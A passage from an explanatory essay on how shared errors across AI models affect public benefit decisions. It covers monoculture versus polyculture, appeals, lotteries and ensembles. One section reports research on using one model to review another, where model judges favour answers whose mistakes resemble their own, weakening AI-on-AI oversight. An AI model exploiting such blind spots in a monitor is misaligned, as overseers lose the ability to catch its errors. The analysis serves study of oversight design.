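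A low estimate can therefore mean that models err independently or that all the models in the sample are alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true of the HELM models. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups, and this split seemed to match the models' developers better than their strengths, so the researchers conclude that some real monoculture exists among those models.

Others have tried to measure difficulty separately. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, and even the most detailed version of this measure explained at most about a third of the gap between the models' vote and what independent models would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of smaller, freely downloadable models, and accounting for these hardly changed the correlation between leading models. But the smaller models' errors were barely correlated with the leading models' errors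 (0.07), so this measure could not have explained much. What is hard for people or small models may not be hard for the best models.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares each pair's shared errors with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the question. This corrects for tempting wrong answers, but it treats a mistake that all models share as normal.

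The choice of baseline affects what the agency should do next, but not how many people receive wrong decisions. If two models both refuse Anna's claim, she gets nothing, whatever the reason. If her case is hard for every model, changing suppliers won't help, and the agency needs a lawyer or a clearer statute. But if the models learned the same error in training, a model with different training might catch it.

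### Do people adopt the errors?

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems that help judges interpret and apply the law are high-risk. According to a recital that Corbo quotes, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Human decision-making protects people from a model's errors only if the person deciding does not adopt them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this with forecasts. Spiro first had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate the chances of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research.

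Some of the 0.77 reflects events that nobody could predict. Two forecasters who give every event a 20% chance have identical errors, even if 20% is the best anyone could do. The human figures don't show how much of the 0.77 this explains, because they come from different questions.

Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined forecast of Metaculus users moved towards the models' estimates, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The users were also skilled forecasters, whose combined forecasts were more accurate than those of any of the three models. A caseworker with a backlog and little legal training might defer to a model more readily.

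The models may instead have learned these biases from human writing, as Spiro suggests. Before ChatGPT, the users already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. With only five categories of events, the match could be a coincidence. But if models learn legal errors in the same way, one trained on Norwegian textbooks and judgments from before 2019 would probably have repeated NAV's mistake.

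### A second model as reviewer

An agency could have one model decide claims and another review them. If the first is wrong with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that accept the same false claim. The formula can also show what a reviewer would achieve with the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong.

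| | Equally accurate reviewer, independent errors | Equally accurate reviewer, correlation 0.56 | Small model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions the reviewer disputes | 74 | 32 | 44 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer approves | 6 | 48 | 36 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer disputes | 74 | 32 | 304 |

A leading model from another company would approve 60% of the errors. The small model would catch more of them, but staff would have to review 348 disputed decisions to find 44 mistakes. These numbers come from models choosing between two answers to a prompt, and the correlation could be higher or lower for benefit claims.

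The table also shows why the reviewing model should not make the final decision. An equally accurate reviewer that could overrule the first model would correct 32 decisions and spoil 32 others. A less accurate reviewer would spoil more decisions than it corrected. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to mark other models' answers. The marker gave too little credit to models better than itself, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. As with separately written programs, a person should settle the disputed claims.

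A reviewer from a different model family may help less than its lower correlation suggests. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, using one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version of the test, that share rose slightly. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

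Models that review other models' answers may also favour those similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice test (51% against 41%). All nine models gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

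Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The objection about difficulty applies to this result, among others. The researchers saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions and doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

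Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can prove some shared errors without a reference answer. The agency would ask both models whether Anna is entitled to the supplement for May, and then separately whether she is not. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. In the researchers' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove at least 11% false without anyone knowing the right answers. The check would miss the error in Anna's case if both models counted her wages by payday, because they would then consistently answer that she is not entitled to the supplement.

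## Is one shared automated judge worse than many different ones?

A ministry worried about shared errors could deliberately keep its decisions varied by letting each regional office buy its own program, or by going back to caseworkers who read the statute for themselves. Researchers speak of a monoculture when the same algorithm or very similar ones make all decisions of one kind, and of a polyculture when different algorithms or people make them. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Most arguments about which is better concern hiring and lending, and some of them fail for a benefits office.

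### Two employers and one good candidate

A shared algorithm can make its users worse off even if it is more accurate than anything else they could use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. They then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

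In an invented example, three people apply and only one is suitable. The evaluators make mistakes independently, and nobody can tell the two unsuitable people apart.

| Where the ranking puts the suitable candidate | Employer's own evaluator | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both employers use their own evaluators, the first to choose hires the suitable candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second employer chooses between the suitable candidate and one unsuitable one, and gets it right 70% of the time. That 70% is the 60% of rankings that put the suitable candidate first, plus half of the 20% that put that candidate second, because half the time the first employer has already hired the person ranked higher. So one of the two employers hires the suitable candidate in 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm,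 the second employer takes whoever is second on the same list, and one of the two hires the suitable candidate in only 85% of cases.

The next table gives one employer's chance of hiring the suitable candidate.

| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the competitor does. But once both adopt it, each one's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, its second choice is right only half the time, and a fresh opinion from a less accurate evaluator would be better.

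Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under one standard model of ranking errors, an algorithm with this effect exists no matter how accurate the employers' own evaluators are. Under another standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses in their examples are small. In an example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In an example with three employers, each employer's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

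In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that if employers are free to choose their source of advice, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best they could have achieved together. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A program that misreads a statute gets the same claimants wrong every time, so it would not meet that condition.

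The model also depends on competition, because the second employer is worse off only when the first has hired someone from the pool. Two benefits offices don't compete for Anna, so the result is more relevant to public bodies that choose among applicants for limited places, such as universities or research funders.

### Refused everywhere

Monoculture may also harm the people whom the algorithm judges. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

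homogenization = share of people who fail everywhere / product of the separate failure rates

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three refuse 0.8% of them. If the lenders use the same program, all three refuse the same 20%. The ratio of the share refused by all three to the share expected from independent errors is 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

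Bommasani and colleagues tested how sharing training data affects this ratio, using German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models that each had their own records from the same source. Both groups of models had almost identical error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. In the census data, the overlap in failures was clear for individuals but barely visible for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could have missed it too.

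Sharing a large pretrained model and adapting it to particular tasks had mixed effects. In tests with photographs, the adapted models had less homogeneous failures than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone.

With a single decision-maker the ratio is always 1, because anyone who fails there has failed everywhere. It would be 1 for Anna's supplement even if the program refused every claimant. The ratio becomes useful when a person depends on several agencies. If the housing office and the school meals office both copied the ministry's definition of income, Anna could lose three kinds of help because of the same two paydays.

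The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale might be wrong even if nobody discriminates. On their view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the other applicants, because a private employer doesn't owe them a sensible selection process. Those applicants can still apply elsewhere. But if most employers use one algorithm with the same quirk, the applicants are shut out of a whole sector, and Creel and Hellman think that requires a justification that a quirk doesn't provide.

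The first half of this argument does not apply to benefits. By statute, the ministry owes Anna the 300-euro supplement if she meets the conditions, so even one official who then refuses her on a whim wrongs her. The second half applies with or without software, because only one ministry pays the supplement and a claimant it refuses has nowhere else to apply.

### Does monoculture exclude more people?

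Manish Raghavan, who helped devise the hiring model, and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They reason that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, however many algorithms the employers use. When two employers use the same ranking, someone the first turns down may be next on the list for the second.

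Using different judges also doesn't guarantee that people take turns being left out. Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates. One ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is unemployed again. If they had shared a single ranking, reversing it would have changed who was left out.

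Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome follows from one ranking. In a polyculture, who gets a job depends on many rankings and on the order in which employers hire. This kind of uniformity helped lawyers in Arkansas work out a home-care algorithm's faults from about 150 cases.

A monoculture can also use the knowledge of many judges by combining them into a single system, called an ensemble, that averages their scores, for example. Hedden and Raghavan simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates whose true quality the employers could only estimate. An ensemble that averaged all the employers' estimates chose the best candidates. Employers who each used their own estimate did almost as well, and employers who shared one ordinary estimate did somewhat worse. The simulation assumed that separate employers make independent errors, which makes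 the polyculture look better than it should, because real interviewers share biases, such as underrating people with foreign accents.

These arguments are strong when applied to hiring, but the first depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan grant that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get a job under polyculture, but they object that this amounts to imagining more jobs. They also grant that film awards are different, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

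Benefits are like the fixed score. The ministry has no set number of supplements to hand out, so when the program refuses everyone with two paydays in May, nobody else gets the money instead. A wrong threshold can therefore exclude far more people than a right one, or fewer. If the designers had counted income by the month people earned it, the program would have paid all of these claimants, including those whom two of Anna's three officials would have underpaid.

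### A lottery or a second chance?

Polyculture is appealing in hiring because an applicant whom one employer misjudges can try another. If employers have enough jobs, each wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by three employers in a row. A claimant, however, normally gets one decision from one official. If officials wrongly refuse 20% of qualified claimants, a qualified claimant's risk of wrongful refusal is 20%, the same as with a program that has that error rate.

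Differences among officials only make refusal a matter of luck. An asylum applicant assigned to a judge who grants 5% of cases can't ask for the one who grants 88%.

Claimants who can reapply get something like a second chance if a different official decides each time. Their risk of two wrongful refusals is 4%, whereas an unchanged program would refuse the same 20% again. But repeated applications also help people who don't qualify. If each official wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified claims, someone who doesn't qualify but applies three times has a 14% chance of being accepted. Some people can also apply more often than others. Hedden and Raghavan note that people who can send out more job applications, and so benefit more from polyculture, tend to be wealthier.

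Variety can also help people discover better options. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best argument against monoculture. When everyone relies on the same information, an unlucky early result can put them all off the best option. In simulations where people repeatedly chose between two options, groups that did not share their results were collectively more likely to discover the better one.

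A government can also learn from differences between officials. Maestas and colleagues could estimate how disability insurance affects employment only because some examiners allowed more claims than others. If a program had decided every claim by the same rule, they could not have made that comparison. A government could run a trial instead, but it would have to decide to do so, whereas the examiners produced the evidence by accident.

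### Averages

An ensemble suits public decisions that involve estimating a quantity. Suppose nurses assess how many hours of home care a person needs, and each nurse's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 6 hours. If an agency averages n estimates and the correlation between any two nurses' errors is ρ, the standard deviation falls to:

6 × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If nine nurses make independent errors, the typical error of their average is 2 hours. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7 hours, and adding more nurses could not bring it below 3.3. An agency would also have to pay nine nurses to assess each person. Hedden and Raghavan raise the same doubt about hiring, where asking every manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

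Averaging makes less sense when people disagree about what a law means. The average of the three officials' awards to Anna is 142 euros, which none of their readings supports. An agency that builds an ensemble should therefore keep the separate answers. If the answers fall into distinct groups, the agency's lawyers may need to decide which reading of the law is correct.

### Lotteries

Randomness can break up a monoculture without many judges. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims have a better chance but everyone with a claim has some chance. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a slightly weaker claim does not disappear because someone else's is stronger. They add that always choosing the person with the highest score ignores the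 uncertainty in the predictions.

Suppose three families want one council flat, and the strengths of their claims are in the ratio 5:3:2. If the council always picks the strongest claim, the third family gets nothing, and will get nothing next time if its rivals are just as strong. In a lottery weighted by strength of claim, it has a 20% chance of getting the flat. After five such lotteries, it has a 33% chance of still being without one.

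Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded that fairness requires letting weaker claims sometimes win. Broome gives little argument for this, and perhaps the flat should go to the family with the strongest claim. Even if the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the flat to the first person would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

Whatever the answer for flats, Anna's supplement is different because of a distinction Jain and colleagues draw between claims, which people may have to compare and weigh, and rights, which settle what must be done. They include welfare benefits among their examples of scarce resources. That fits a programme with a capped budget and a waiting list, but a person who meets the conditions of an entitlement has a right to it. Drawing lots for an entitlement would mean knowingly refusing some people who qualify.

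The case for randomness looks best near a threshold, where measurement is least reliable. If a disability benefit requires 12 points and one assessor awards 11, another might well have awarded 12. But unlike a hospital with one kidney and two patients, which has to turn someone away, a benefits agency can collect more evidence or give the claimant the benefit of the doubt.

An agency could still choose decisions at random for an official to check. The official would decide each case without seeing the program's answer, and if the two disagreed, the agency would have reason to look at similar cases. The sample should include cases far from the threshold as well as near it. Anna's supplement runs out at an income of 1,600 euros, and the program calculates that she earned 1,800 in May. A check of everyone within 100 euros of the limit would miss her, because the program's mistaken definition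 of income puts her 200 euros over.

### A separate judge on appeal

An appeal body can add an independent second decision to a uniform first one. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 2% of claimants, and a tribunal that reads the law for itself gets 10% of appeals wrong. If everyone who is wrongly refused appeals, 0.2% of claimants are still wrongly refused after the appeal.

In Michigan, however, appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases. If the same share of wrongly refused claimants appealed here, the error rate would fall from 2% to just under 1.9%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on whether the agency applies the tribunal's decisions to people who never appealed.

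The tribunal also has to reason independently of the agency in practice. Its members could read the statute and the claimant's evidence before they see the agency's guidance. If they use a language model for legal research, it should at least be a different model from the one that refused the claim, although different models make many of the same mistakes. Even a separate judge isn't guaranteed to catch the agency's errors. The Dutch Council of State was independent of the tax office but shared its harsh reading of the childcare law for years.

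### More models, same files

An agency that wanted several automated judges would probably train them on its own past decisions. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when several models trained on a single dataset can avoid all failing on the same person, and find that it depends on why the models fail.

Sometimes the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual work pattern. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including no such claimant. Ten models trained on this sample may then all wrongly refuse such a person, because none was trained on an example. With 3,000 cases the chance falls to 5%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing extra data of this kind.

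In other cases, the failure comes from random choices in training. Retraining the model on the same data can then help, if the training method is accurate enough and gives stable results from one sample to another. Another option is to train separate models on each half of the data. In an idealised setting, the guaranteed upper limit on how often both models fail can be lower than the limit for one model trained on all the data.

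Training systems on separate data may not stop them from making the same errors if they are all built on the same pretrained model. Suppose two pretrained models are equally common, and systems built on the first wrongly refuse a certain claimant 10% of the time, while systems built on the second do so 50% of the time. If three systems each use an independently chosen pretrained model, the probability that all three refuse the claimant is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they share one, the probability is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, or 6.3%.

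These results assume that the training examples are labeled correctly. NAV's old files would have contained thousands of cases in which caseworkers had wrongly stopped benefits because of a trip to Spain or Italy. Models trained on separate halves of those files would all have learned the same misreading.

### Officials who refuse

Many human judges may also protect people in a way that many programs do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that this check weakens as AI replaces those people. In a benefits office, an official who notices a bad rule can complain or quietly decline to apply it. If a rule needs 1,000 officials to carry it out and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of objecting publicly, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

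That calculation assumes that officials decide independently, and NAV's caseworkers mostly did not. They had the same manual, and the few doubts they posted on the internal forum never reached the directorate. Still, officials have sometimes resisted. Colorado's caseworkers entered false data to make a faulty program give the right result. In Michigan, a contractor recommended automating fraud decisions partly because staff were reluctant to accuse people.

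But officials can obstruct good rules by the same means. In the American South, county registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in much of the region. The registrars were hundreds of separate officials, yet they excluded the same people. In 2015, after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, a Kentucky county clerk, Kim Davis, refused to issue marriage licences that a program would have issued.

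An agency could let officials pause a debt or a cancellation, state their reasons and send the case to a lawyer, but not let them hold back a payment that the program had approved. The Australian officers whose software cancelled unemployment benefits had no such power. For this to work, the agency would still need enough staff who see individual cases and know the law well enough to doubt the program.
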